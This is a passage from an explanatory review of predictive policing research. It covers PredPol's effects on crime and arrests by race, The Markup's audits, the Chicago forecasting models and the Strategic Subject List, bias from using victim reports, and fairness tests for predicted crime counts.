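The software chooses boxes that already have more crime, so comparing predicted boxes with other places reveals little about the effects of patrols. Jabri avoided this problem in the large jurisdiction mentioned earlier, which had a rule of 24 boxes per district. More than a million people live there, of whom 15–20% are Black, 40–45% white and 25–30% Hispanic.

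Until 20 November 2019, PredPol chose the jurisdiction's daytime boxes using aggravated assaults, robberies, vehicle thefts, burglaries from vehicles and calls about shots fired. From that date it also used burglaries of homes and businesses. The map still carried the label "All Crimes", so officers had no obvious sign that anything had changed. PredPol kept calculating boxes from the old list of crimes but didn't send them to anyone.

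For example, a box might be on the old list in both October and January. In October officers receive it. By January, places with more burglaries have pushed it off the new list, so officers no longer receive it, although its risk under the old formula is still high. Jabri compared boxes in these two situations with a regression whose main terms were:

crimes = β × (old-list box, sent) + δ × (old-list box) + ξ × (new-list box, sent) + controls

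The δ term captures what old-list boxes have in common, whether or not officers receive them, and β is the effect of sending a box to officers. The controls include each box's fixed characteristics, its recent crime history and changes over time in its district. The data cover 8,224 boxes from 20 May 2019 to 1 March 2020, just before the pandemic. The effects below are per 1,000 boxes per day shift, and the 95% intervals come from Jabri's standard errors.

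| Outcome | Average in PredPol boxes | Effect of sending the box | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crime in the box | 9.3 | −2.9 | −5.8 to −0.01 |
| Serious crime in the box and the eight around it | 25.3 | −4.8 | −9.2 to −0.4 |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 to +1.1 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 to +1.6 |

Serious crime here means aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and vehicle theft. A district with 24 boxes reaches 1,000 box-shifts in about six weeks, so the estimate implies roughly 25 fewer serious crimes per district per year. That would be a useful result for patrols that officers fit in between calls, but the interval nearly includes zero, so the true effect could be much smaller.

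Crime fell by more across all nine boxes than in the central box alone, so it did not simply move to the neighboring boxes. Offenders could still have moved further away, as they may have done in the Bogotá street experiment. But the Bogotá patrols stayed on the same streets for eight months, while nearly half of the boxes on Jabri's old list appeared on it for fewer than six shifts in nine months. Offenders have little chance to learn and avoid a pattern that changes so often.

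The comparison works only if the boxes that dropped off the list were like those that stayed on it. Those that dropped off probably had fewer burglaries, which would make unpatrolled boxes look safer and hide some of the patrols' deterrent effect. Jabri's controls should remove much of this problem. A larger problem is that the department did not track its cars. The rise in calls about shots fired suggests that officers did go to the boxes, but nobody knows how often or for how long.

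As a check, Jabri used a neural network to reconstruct PredPol's risk scores and compared boxes just above and just below the cut-off for the list. The estimated reduction was 5.0 serious crimes per 1,000 boxes, or 64% of the average. Jabri dropped the 8% of boxes that the network misclassified, many of which were probably close to the cut-off, where missing data matters most for this method. A 64% reduction from brief patrols is also hard to believe. The check supports the direction of the main result more than its size.

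### Arrests by race inside the boxes

Patrols in the boxes affected arrests of Black and white people unequally. Jabri estimated the number of arrests for aggravated assault and robbery in each group with and without the patrols.

| Arrests for serious violence, per 1,000 boxes per shift | Without patrols | With patrols | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.41 | 0.08 | −82% |
| Black people | 0.99 | 0.91 | −8% |
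| Hispanic people | 0.10 | 0.11 | +19% |

Only the fall in arrests of white people was statistically significant, so the disparity grew mainly because of that fall rather than a rise in arrests of Black people. Evidence that the changes differed between Black and white people was weak within the boxes (p = 0.085) and stronger when Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes (p = 0.019).

These rates correspond to very few arrests. One district had about 4,400 box-shifts in the six months before the change. For that many box-shifts, Jabri's rates imply about two arrests of white people for serious violence without patrols and fewer than one with them. Even across many districts, a few arrests could alter the result.

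If the pattern is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Patrols might deter white offenders more than Black offenders, or they might deter both groups equally while officers arrest a larger share of the Black people who still offend. Recorded serious crime fell by about 31%. If offending by each group had fallen by that much, an 8% fall in arrests of Black people would mean that they were arrested more often per offence. As Jabri notes, the results are consistent with racially disproportionate enforcement, but arrest data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

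Arrests for serious property crime showed no clear racial difference. They fell by an estimated 70% for Black people and 100% for white people, and the 100% drop is another sign that the percentages are based on few arrests.

Traffic enforcement would be a more direct sign of unequal treatment, because officers choose which drivers to stop. Traffic incidents seemed to rise when police received a box, as did arrests of Black people in those incidents, but neither increase was statistically significant at the 5% level. The difference between Black and white people in the effect on traffic arrests was barely significant (p = 0.047). With several types of arrest to test, one result this close to the threshold could be chance. It deserves to be taken seriously mainly because it fits other research on offences that officers discover.

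### Which way the loop runs

The direction of the feedback loop depended on the type of crime. In Jabri's jurisdiction, patrols reduced recorded serious crime, so deterrence outweighed any increase in recording. For these crimes, the loop would tend to correct itself instead of amplifying itself as it did in the urn model.

Calls about shots fired, by contrast, rose when police received a box, perhaps because officers heard gunfire or because residents were more willing to call with a patrol nearby. PredPol used these calls as an input, so the extra ones would have made the box more likely to return to the list. But the increase was about a fifth as large as the fall in serious crime, so if PredPol gave each record equal weight, the total number of records going into it would have fallen.

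Traffic incidents probably rose too, though this jurisdiction did not use them for prediction. A department that did would risk sending patrols back to places where earlier patrols had produced the records. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh, warns of similar feedback from drug arrests and other victimless crimes. The Pittsburgh forecasts used crimes reported to police.

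The racial gap in arrests would not feed back into PredPol's forecasts in this jurisdiction, because the inputs there were offences and calls, not arrests. The gap would still affect the people arrested, so a department could widen racial disparities in policing even with a self-correcting forecast.

### Who lived where the predictions fell

Jabri studied one unnamed jurisdiction, but an earlier security lapse had let reporters examine dozens. PredPol had left its reports on an unprotected server, which reporters found through a link on the Los Angeles police website, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, worked on the data with the technology site Gizmodo. It kept 5.9 million predictions for 38 police and sheriff's departments, made between February 2018 and January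 2021.

The Markup matched each prediction to a census block group, an area with roughly 600 to 3,000 residents. It then compared the most-targeted 5% of block groups in each department's jurisdiction with the jurisdiction as a whole.

| Group | Departments (of 38) where the group's share was higher in the most-targeted areas | Median correlation with number of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 0.16 |
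| Latino residents | 21 | 0.14 |
| Asian residents | 13 | −0.07 |
| White residents | 8 | −0.26 |
| Households under $45,000 | 27 | 0.27 |
| Households over $200,000 | 8 | −0.21 |

The Markup found that the most-targeted areas had a higher proportion of "Black or Latino" residents in 32 departments. That number could be quite high by chance if it included departments where either group was over-represented. The separate results for each group are more informative, and they show a real but uneven pattern. On average, the Black share of the population was 28% higher in the most-targeted areas than in the jurisdiction as a whole, and the white share was 17% lower. Predictions were at least as closely related to low income as to race.

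The correlations are weak partly because a block group is much larger than a PredPol box. The Markup also looked at individual blocks, using 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In 36 of the 46 that were mostly white, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the block group as a whole. This suggests the main analysis understated the disparity, although the sample was only 2% of all block groups.

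The racial makeup of an area's residents is also an imperfect measure of whom a patrol affects. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions fell on car parks and shops in wealthier white areas, and the analysis counted them as targeting nearby residents. Officers there would meet shoppers and workers, whose race the census records only where they live.

Some neighbourhoods received a very large number of predictions. PredPol's software made 12,187 in under two years for one block group in Jacksonville, Texas, which had 1,810 residents. PredPol said the police department had set up too many shifts, which produced repeat predictions. The Markup kept these predictions in its analysis because the department had received them.

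### The company's reply

Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, told The Markup that the news outlet's data were erroneous and incomplete, but he did not explain what was missing. He pointed to the repeats in Jacksonville's data and to reports that the company had generated for internal tests after departments stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed predictions from outside the dates when each department used PredPol.

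His more substantial argument was that the software has no information about race, and that the areas with more boxes were those where residents reported more crime. That reasonably describes a burglary forecast. But residents can report more crime because they suffer more of it or because they are more willing to call the police, and the Bogotá simulation showed how much differences in willingness to report can distort a map.

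The reply does not apply well to drug offences. PredPol had responded to the Oakland study by saying it did not predict drug crime, but The Markup found nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald said the company advised departments not to include offences that depend on officers' discretion, but let them decide. At least one customer had therefore made the kind of forecast that Lum and Isaac warned about.

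PredPol also knew of the disparity from research by one of its founders. That research, a 2018 study of Indianapolis summarised by The Markup, estimated that PredPol would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a method that reduced the gap but made the predictions less accurate. MacDonald said the company had not adopted the method because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

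That answer may be right, but The Markup had no independent count of offences, so it could not tell how much of the disparity in predictions came from unequal offending and how much from unequal recording. Victim surveys show higher rates of serious violence among poor people, so some of the disparity probably reflects real differences in offending, but the drug predictions are much harder to defend.

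The effect on policing is also unclear. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident, but arrests were no more common on days with a prediction than on days without one. Officers could already have been making many arrests in those areas. Some departments may barely have used the software. Plainfield, New Jersey, logged visits to fewer than 2% of its predicted boxes, and the police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they never passed the predictions on to individual officers.

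Court cases are also unlikely to reveal which arrests followed a prediction. According to The Markup, the National District Attorneys Association asked some of its members, and none had heard of the software coming up in a case. A defendant whom officers stopped in an area where the software had predicted crime would probably never learn about the prediction.

### How often a prediction came true

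In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), reporters used Plainfield's patrol logs to check the accuracy of 23,631 predictions made for the city between 25 February and 18 December 2018. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a crime of the predicted type later reported to police. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1% for burglary.

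The check left out boxes that officers had visited. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that if no crime occurred in a patrolled box during a shift, the prediction may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented the crime. Plainfield was the only city with enough data to remove those boxes. If officers failed to log some visits, a few prevented crimes could still have counted as failed predictions.

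Plainfield's success rate of under 0.5% is hard to judge without the rate for boxes chosen by an analyst or by a simple count of past crimes. In the jurisdiction Jabri studied, PredPol boxes averaged 9.3 serious crimes per 1,000 day shifts, so a box had none on at least 99% of those shifts. That average was still 5.5 times the average for all the boxes that PredPol selected at any time over three years. Software can identify riskier places and still be wrong about almost every individual shift, because a box covers about one city block and serious crime is rare.

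The low success rate matters for people who live in a predicted box, because an officer who treats a prediction as a reason to suspect them will nearly always be wrong. In the places The Markup mapped, those people were disproportionately Black, Latino or poor. The check also counts a prediction as a failure when a crime occurred but the victim didn't report it, so it measures accuracy only for recorded crime.

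### A forecast turned on the police

Jany (2022), in *Researchers use AI to predict crime, biased policing in major U.S. cities*, reported that a University of Chicago team led by Ishanu Chattopadhyay had built a crime-prediction model that could also reveal unequal enforcement. The team wanted to use it to audit how arrests respond to crime in richer and poorer neighbourhoods. Police did not use the model to direct patrols.

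1. They divided Chicago into squares about 1,000 feet across and recorded, for each day, whether each had a violent crime, a property crime or an arrest for such a crime.
2. The model learned which past events in one square helped to predict later events in another, with delays of up to 60 days.
3. The researchers raised the crime rate in the model's input data by up to 10% and had it predict arrests a week later. With a 10% rise, predicted arrests rose by 15–18% in one set of squares, mostly in better-off areas, and fell by about 36% in the rest.
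4. They concluded that when crime rises, police shift resources from poor neighbourhoods to wealthy ones.

Press coverage emphasised the model's accuracy of about 90%. That figure is close to a standard score called the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen square and day with a crime above one without. The share of predicted crimes that happened is a different measure, and in Chicago it was less than half, even though the team allowed an error of one day either way.

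The model can forecast well and still be wrong at step 3, because it learned which events tend to follow others in ordinary data, not what would happen if someone raised the crime rate. The size of the predicted response is a reason to doubt it. If each set of squares normally had 500 arrests, the richer set would gain about 75 and the poorer set would lose 180. If the poorer set normally had 900 arrests and the richer set 100, the loss would be 324 and the gain only about 15. Moving officers across a city could explain equal gains and losses, but not such a large fall in total arrests.

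The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in the raw records. Crime in Chicago rises from February to summer by roughly the same percentage in rich and poor areas. Over four years, as crime rose, arrests per crime increased in wealthy communities and fell elsewhere. Arrests also tended to fall in a poorer community the day after they rose in a wealthy neighbouring one.

This is better evidence than the altered forecasts because it does not depend on the model. But the team had no deployment data, so it does not show where officers were. Arrests per crime can also change because the mix of crimes changes. The wealthy communities included the Loop and the Near North Side, Chicago's main business and shopping districts, where summer may bring more shoplifting. Store guards often catch shoplifters on the spot, so shoplifting leads to arrest more often than burglary does. Comparing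 arrest rates for one offence at a time would help to rule out this explanation.

Jany also reported similar results in seven other cities, but Chattopadhyay's team had no arrest data for them. In those cities, the team found that after an artificial rise in crime, the model predicted fewer crimes a week later in poorer areas. The team inferred that police had withdrawn and were recording less crime. A simpler explanation is that unusually bad weeks tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, a pattern a good forecasting model would learn. The evidence for unequal enforcement therefore comes mostly from Chicago, and that evidence concerns income, since the team did not test for race.

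If the Chicago finding is right, poor neighbourhoods get too little response to serious crime. This is compatible with the complaint that they get too many patrols, because officers may make many stops and drug arrests in a neighbourhood while solving few of its robberies. Chattopadhyay's team left drug crimes out of its analysis. Fogliato and colleagues' finding that Black offenders were less likely to face arrest when their victims were Black is consistent with this pattern. Chattopadhyay's team warned against using its results to justify heavier enforcement in Black and Latino areas. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), an interview study in Chicago, describes the meaning of the team's bias finding as socially contested.

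The newest Chicago study, published in October 2026, also suggests that bad data could lead to too little policing. Jiang and colleagues trained a recent forecasting model on crime records from 2022 to 2024, then retrained it with some of those records deleted. When the deleted records came from communities where one ethnic group was the majority, the model generally missed more crimes affecting that group and raised fewer false alarms. The effect was largest for Black-majority communities, while Asian-majority communities were an exception.

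Jiang and colleagues treated a false alarm as potential over-policing and a missed crime as potential under-policing, and divided each error among ethnic groups by their share of the neighbourhood's population. The study involved no patrols, and it judged forecasts against the original records, which were themselves incomplete. It shows how sensitive a forecast is to missing reports, but not which Chicago communities have the most missing reports.

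### What each design can identify

None of these studies followed separate groups of districts for years, so the long-run feedback loop remains untested in the field. They also differ in whether they measure predictions, patrols or arrests.

| Evidence | Can identify | Cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| Brantingham and colleagues, Los Angeles, 2018 | Whether using software instead of an analyst for a day changes the racial mix of arrests | Bias shared by both methods, modest changes inside the boxes, or long-run feedback |
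| Jabri, unnamed jurisdiction, 2023 | How sending a box to police affects recorded crime and arrests there | How long officers stayed, or why arrests of white people fell more |
| The Markup, 38 departments, 2021 | Who lived in the areas with the most predictions | Whether predictions exceeded actual crime, or whether patrols followed them |
| The Markup, Plainfield, 2023 | How often a box with no logged patrol had a matching reported crime | Unreported crimes, or whether another method would have done better |
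| Chattopadhyay's team, Chicago, 2022 | How arrests and recorded crime move together in richer and poorer areas | Where officers went, whether rising crime caused the change, or the role of race |
| Jiang and colleagues, Chicago, 2026 | How deleting records changes a forecast's errors in different communities | Which records are really missing, or how police would respond |

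## Choosing what the model predicts

In November 2019 the jurisdiction that Jabri studied added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes PredPol predicted. Officers began receiving different boxes because the target variable, the quantity the model predicts, had changed, not because crime had moved.

Suppose police record 400 thefts and 4 shootings a year in a shopping district, and 150 thefts and 20 shootings in a poor residential district. A department that sends patrols where a model predicts the most recorded crime will send them to the shopping district, but if the model predicts only shootings, it will send them to the residential district. Both forecasts may be accurate. The department could instead combine the two crimes into a weighted total, but data can't determine how many thefts a shooting should count as. If each shooting counts as ten thefts, the shopping district ranks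 first, by 440 to 350. If each counts as twenty, the residential district ranks first, by 550 to 480.

The target may also measure crime better for some groups than for others, a problem called label bias. If arrests follow 40% of one group's offences and 20% of another's, a model that predicts arrests perfectly will give the first group twice the risk for the same behaviour. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai raise this problem with COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. They argue that choosing what to predict is a normative decision, and that when rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending, a model can become less accurate at predicting rearrest while becoming more accurate at predicting reoffending.

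### Seven possible targets

The table compares the main quantities a forecasting model could predict. The Los Angeles figures follow from numbers given earlier, and the Chicago figures are averages over the city's 277 police beats.

| Target | Who creates the record | What makes recording vary by neighbourhood | How common | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All arrests | Officers | Patrols, officers' discretion, share of cases solved | About 24,000 a year in Los Angeles | Planning jail and court capacity |
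| Drug arrests | Officers, often after a stop | Where officers patrol and whom they search | Common where police look, rare elsewhere | Very little patrolling; perhaps treatment services |
| All recorded crime | Victims, witnesses and officers | Willingness to report, and patrols | About 180,000 a year in Los Angeles | Overall staffing |
| Emergency calls | Residents and call-takers | Trust in police; several people may report one incident | Very common, but many involve no crime | Placing cars for a fast response |
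| Burglary reports | Victims, then the officer who writes the report | Willingness to report, and whether police accept the complaint | Common in a city, rare in any one box | Short patrols, advice on locks and lighting |
| Shootings or homicides | Police, hospitals and witnesses | Very little | About 10 shooting victims and 1.5 homicides per Chicago beat per year | Violence-prevention services, patrols over a wider area |
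| Survey-based victimisation | Interviewers | Who agrees to answer, and how openly | Too few respondents for small areas | Dividing resources between districts, checking other data |

Whether a forecast is useful or misleading depends on the decision it informs. An arrest forecast suits a county planning its jail, because the county needs to know how many people police will arrest, whether or not those arrests are fair. The same forecast is a poor reason to send more patrols, because extra patrols can lead to more arrests, which then raise the next forecast.

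A broad category such as all recorded crime is not neutral. It consists mostly of minor offences, so it gives more weight to places with many thefts. In the Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues, switching PredPol from assault records to all crime records largely reversed which racial group's neighbourhoods its patrols drifted towards.

### Replacing arrests with victim reports

Many people who object to arrest data propose using victims' reports instead. Some companies, including PredPol and Azavea, said they already did. Azavea defended its HunchLab software by saying it predicted property and violent crime from these reports. Using victims' reports addresses the problem in the Oakland study, where the records depended on patrols.

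But the victim still has to call, and an officer still has to accept the complaint. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (2024) cites research on an area where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain at all. Reporting can also change quickly. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee, where residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. A model trained on those reports could predict less crime because residents had lost trust in the police, even if crime had not fallen.

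Akpinar and colleagues designed their Bogotá simulation to test a system that used only victim reports. They first generated far more crimes than they needed around 14 points spread across the city, with each crime able to trigger others nearby. From these, they randomly selected a set of "true" crimes in each district to match the number of victims in the survey, scaled down to a fortieth of the population to save computing time. They then included each true crime in the model's data with a probability equal to the district's reporting rate.

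The next table works through the two steps for Kennedy and Usaquén, using the survey's rates.

| | Usaquén | Kennedy | Kennedy ÷ Usaquén |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 501,999 | 1,088,443 | 2.2 |
| Residents victimised in half a year | 18% | 13% | 0.7 |
| True crimes in six simulated years | 27,100 | 42,400 | 1.6 |
| Victims who reported | 13% | 28% | 2.2 |
| Reported crimes in six simulated years | 3,500 | 11,900 | 3.4 |

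Kennedy had 1.6 times as much crime as Usaquén but 3.4 times as many reports. As a control, Akpinar and colleagues trained a model on all crimes, reported or not. It predicted about the right number of hot spots in every district, so the formula worked when its data were complete. The model trained only on reported crimes predicted an average of 3.3 too many hot spots per day in Kennedy.

The researchers also measured how much true crime a box needed before the model would select it for patrol. In Kennedy, the least dangerous box selected had, on average, 0.27 expected crimes a day. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, a district where only 15% of victims reported crimes, it had 0.73, or 2.7 times as many.

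Rafael Uribe Uribe is under-protected, so its residents suffer crimes that a patrol might have prevented. People in Kennedy may instead face stops and searches that the level of crime does not justify. Under-protection is probably harder to notice, because unreported burglaries don't appear in police files and absent officers make no stops to record. Cutting patrols in Kennedy would help Rafael Uribe Uribe only if the department moved those patrols there.

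Over- and under-prediction in the simulation did not correspond to how wealthy a district was. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, had the lowest reporting rate, but Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, was also below average at 17%. The districts with too many predicted hot spots ranged from middle class to poor. The survey data did not include victims' race, so the study shows that victim reports can badly distort a forecast but not that the distortion would affect a particular racial group.

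Akpinar and colleagues suspect that Usaquén's victims reported little partly because they suffered more burglary and theft, which people may take less seriously than violence. If so, the simulation overstates the problem for a model that predicts a single offence, because the simulation applied one reporting rate to every crime in a district. Replacing arrests with victim reports still clearly improves most forecasts, because they then depend less on where officers search, although they depend more on who is willing to call.

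### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Developers of person-based forecasts face the same choice of target. In 2013 Chicago police tried out the Strategic Subject List, a list of people at risk of gun violence, which the city dropped in 2019. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the first version for the research organisation RAND in *Predictions put into practice*. That version predicted who would become a homicide victim, an outcome that police records measure well.

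The inputs, however, were arrests. The model counted how many times police had arrested a person alongside someone who later became a homicide victim, as well as links one step further away, through a shared associate. Neither count required the person to have done anything violent. The police then chose 426 people, 77% of them Black, based partly on their scores and partly on police intelligence.

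Over the following year Chicago had 405 homicide victims, three of whom were on the list. Of the people listed, 0.7% were killed, compared with 0.4% of 17,754 others who had similar links but were not on it. Saunders and colleagues weighted those others to resemble the listed group and found that being on the list did not make people any safer. The list also did not reduce the city's homicides beyond a fall that had already begun.

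However, listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Only nine of them were arrested for one, and the study's standard error implies a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 6.7. District commanders had received almost no guidance on how to use the list, and most told officers to contact the people on it. Police officials told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked for suspects in this list of likely victims, which may explain the arrests.

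The Chicago Police Department (2016) replied that the model in the study was nothing like the one it was then using. The model had changed, but the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

By version 5, the model predicted whether a person would become a "party to violence", meaning a victim or an offender in a shooting, within 18 months. This target combined a well-measured outcome with a badly measured one, since police learn of most shooting victims but identify few shooters. An officer also could not tell from a single score whether someone needed protection or posed a threat. The inputs included past victimisation, age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, and supposed gang membership.

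Only people arrested in the previous four years received a score, and 399,412 people had scores by July 2018. The Chicago Office of Inspector General noted that an arrest for speeding could put a person in the model, while a gunshot victim with no arrests would be left out. An arrest counted even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person. Police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. In the department's data, 16% of scored people were confirmed gang members, though one district commander guessed that 95% were members or associates.

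For years outsiders could not establish how many people Chicago police treated as being "on the list". Upturn (2017), a technology-policy group, mentions figures from 426 to 30,000. The *Chicago Sun-Times* won access to the data after a legal fight. According to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, the list included people whom prosecutors had never charged with a violent crime or illegal gun possession, and police used scores to choose targets for busts.

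In his 2024 talk *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, Hollywood argued that the public had misunderstood the Chicago models, which he described as largely victim-prediction systems that police never managed to build into their work. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but the public's fears had some basis in the department's own rules. Its orders named the score as one possible criterion for a programme of tougher prosecution, and people whom police had warned because of their score could face harsher charges at their next arrest.

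### Predicting shooting victims

In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues used similar Chicago data but predicted only victimization, not offending. In the early 2010s, fewer than 10% of the city's nonfatal shootings led to an arrest, so arrest records contain little information about most shooters. Police are much less likely to miss victims, because nearly all of them seek medical care and Illinois law requires hospitals to report gunshot wounds to the police.

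The model estimated each person's risk of suffering a gunshot wound in the next 18 months. It covered anyone with at least one arrest, or at least two reported victimisations, in the previous 50 months. The researchers built 1,411 inputs from police records, including past arrests, past victimisation and the records of people involved in the same incidents. They trained the model on earlier periods and tested it on 327,181 people over the 18 months from April 2018.

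Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (almost 17%) became shooting victims, which is 106 times the rate for the whole city. Heller and colleagues estimate that a programme that halved the group's risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person.

The model's predictions were also right on average for each racial group. The average predicted risk for Black people in the data was 2.2 times that for others, and their actual rate of victimisation matched the predictions. The model slightly overestimated the risk for Hispanic people with the highest predicted risk. Leaving race out of the inputs hardly changed the results.

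The model still could not score people who had too little contact with the police, which excluded a third of the city's 4,244 shooting victims. The model covered 78% of Black male victims but half or fewer of the victims in other groups. When the prediction leads to an offer of help, heavy policing of Black men makes them easier for the programme to find, and the programme will miss many women and white and Hispanic men.

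Heller and colleagues advise against using the predictions to direct police. The people on such a list are likely victims, and the study doesn't show that they are also likely shooters. In a related programme, READI Chicago, a similar model helped community organisations decide whom to offer voluntary services, and the police received no information about the men. Outreach workers referred other men. Among those, serious violence fell only for the men the model also rated as high risk, so the two methods worked better together.

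### When arrest history stays in the model

Predicting an outcome that is measured more accurately greatly reduces label bias, but arrest records used as inputs can still distort the forecast. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 men with a 10% risk of becoming a shooting victim and 100 with a 2% risk. The model's inputs include where each man lives and whether he has an arrest record, but not his risk group. Police patrol one neighbourhood much more heavily than the other.

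| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk men with an arrest record | 80 | 40 |
| Low-risk men with an arrest record | 40 | 10 |
| Predicted risk with an arrest record | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| Predicted risk without one | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| Average predicted risk | 6% | 6% |

The average predicted risk is exactly right in both neighbourhoods, because the model has learned that an arrest is weaker evidence of risk where arrests are common. But if a programme selects every man with a predicted risk above 7%, it will include 40 low-risk men from the heavily policed neighbourhood and 10 from the lightly policed one. It will also miss 20 high-risk men in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 60 in the lightly policed one. A counselling programme would therefore leave more high-risk men without help in the lightly policed neighbourhood, while the burden of police visits would fall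 mainly on low-risk men in the heavily policed one.

Heller and colleagues acknowledge that such ranking errors can occur between groups and within them, even when group averages are correct. The model may also be unable to adjust for differences in policing that do not appear in its data, such as one squad on a beat arresting people far more readily than another.

Dropping arrest history makes the model find fewer victims. Among the 4,244 people with the highest predicted risk, the full model found 486 victims. It found 432 without a person's own arrests, and 383 when the records of associates were also removed. Arrest records therefore reflect danger as well as policing. Finding 54 more victims may be a good reason to keep a person's own arrests in a model used to offer a voluntary service. It is a much weaker reason if the model is used for surveillance or tougher charges, because an earlier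 doubtful arrest could then help to bring about the next one.

### Estimating crimes that police never recorded

A department could also keep reports as its target and try to correct them for underreporting. In Bogotá, dividing reported crimes by the local reporting rate often put hot spots in the wrong boxes, mainly because of chance variation in how many crimes were reported. If a box has ten crimes, the chance that none are reported is 4% at a 28% reporting rate and 25% at a 13% rate.

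The correction also depends on how accurately the survey measures reporting rates. If each of Bogotá's 19 districts supplied an equal share of the 10,000 respondents, Usaquén's reporting rate would be based on about 95 victims, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If the true rate were 20% instead of 13%, the department should multiply reports by 5, not 7.7. The simulation treated the survey rates as exact, so a real correction would probably do worse than the simulated one.

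Surveys also usually classify victims by where they live, but police need to know where the crime happened, which may be in a different district. Akpinar and colleagues recommend asking victims for both places. Even then, a victim survey can show whether victims reported a crime to the police, but not whether the police recorded it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* treats reporting and recording as one step because local police forces can rarely supply separate figures for each.

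Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, looked for gaps in crime reporting using police records alone. They divided Mexico City into 1,058 small areas and described each by the timing and type of its recorded crimes. For each area, the software found others with similar patterns, often in distant parts of the city. It then measured how far the area's profile differed from theirs, because a large difference marks a place worth investigating.

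The method does not show whether an unusual area has missing reports or unusual crime. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues say that determining this would require victim surveys or other independent data. The method may also miss an area where few victims report crimes if reporting is also low in similar areas. A city could use it to decide where to conduct a survey, but would still need the survey.

Even a known reporting rate helps only if people use it. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025, preliminary draft) describes an experiment in which 182 Colombian police captains guessed which of two invented neighbourhoods had more crime. For example, a neighbourhood with 120 reports and a 75% reporting rate had 160 crimes, while one with 100 reports and a 50% rate had 200. Captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood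 with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time when they had to adjust for reporting rates. Those who ignored reporting rates also tended to overrule an algorithm that adjusted for those rates.

### Rare crimes and common ones

The best-recorded crimes are too rare to predict reliably for the small boxes and short shifts that patrol software uses. Even a whole beat has only about ten shooting victims per year, so its count varies a lot by chance. If two beats have the same true rate of ten a year, and shootings happen independently, one beat will have at least twice as many victims as the other in about one year out of six. Retaliation makes shootings cluster, so real counts will vary more.

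Adding up five years of records would reduce the chance of such a gap to about one in a thousand, but a gang conflict that ended four years ago would still attract patrols. A department could instead combine neighbouring beats, but then officers could no longer use the forecast to decide which street to visit.

Drug arrests have the opposite problem. Chance explains almost none of the fourfold gap between the drug records of North and South, the two hypothetical districts. A forecast built on such records would look stable and precise but would be wrong about where drug crime happens.

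Burglary and robbery reports fall between these extremes and are probably the best available choice for planning nightly patrols, if someone checks how reporting varies across the city. Shootings are better suited to slower decisions, such as which areas should get a violence-prevention programme for the next year, and drug arrests are a poor basis for either kind of decision.

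## Testing a predicted count for racial fairness

Even when a model predicts a sensible target, a department or its auditor may want to know whether the predictions treat racial groups fairly. Researchers do not agree on one test. Berk, Heidari and colleagues distinguish at least six kinds of fairness for the risk scores that courts use in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*. Most arguments about predicted crime counts concern four tests, three of which compare the model's output with recorded crime.

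### Four tests

In the table, *P* is the predicted count for an area and *R* is the count that police later record there. Each average covers all areas where one particular racial group is the majority.

| Test | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average predictions | average *P* is the same for both groups | The model predicts as much crime in Black areas as in white ones |
| Calibration | average *R* among areas with *P* = *c* is the same for both groups, for every *c* | A prediction of 100 means the same thing wherever it appears |
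| Equal average error | average (*R* − *P*) is the same for both groups | The model does not run higher for one group than for the other |
| Proportional patrols | share of patrols ÷ share of crime is the same for both groups | Each group's areas get patrols in line with their crime |

The raw disparity is the unadjusted difference between groups in average prediction. Many neighbourhoods are racially mixed, so researchers often split each area's predicted count between groups according to their share of the residents, then divide each group's total by its population. Wu and Frias-Martinez include a penalty based on this per-capita version in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*. Medical researchers also use the average-error test, which *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) calls the mean residual difference.

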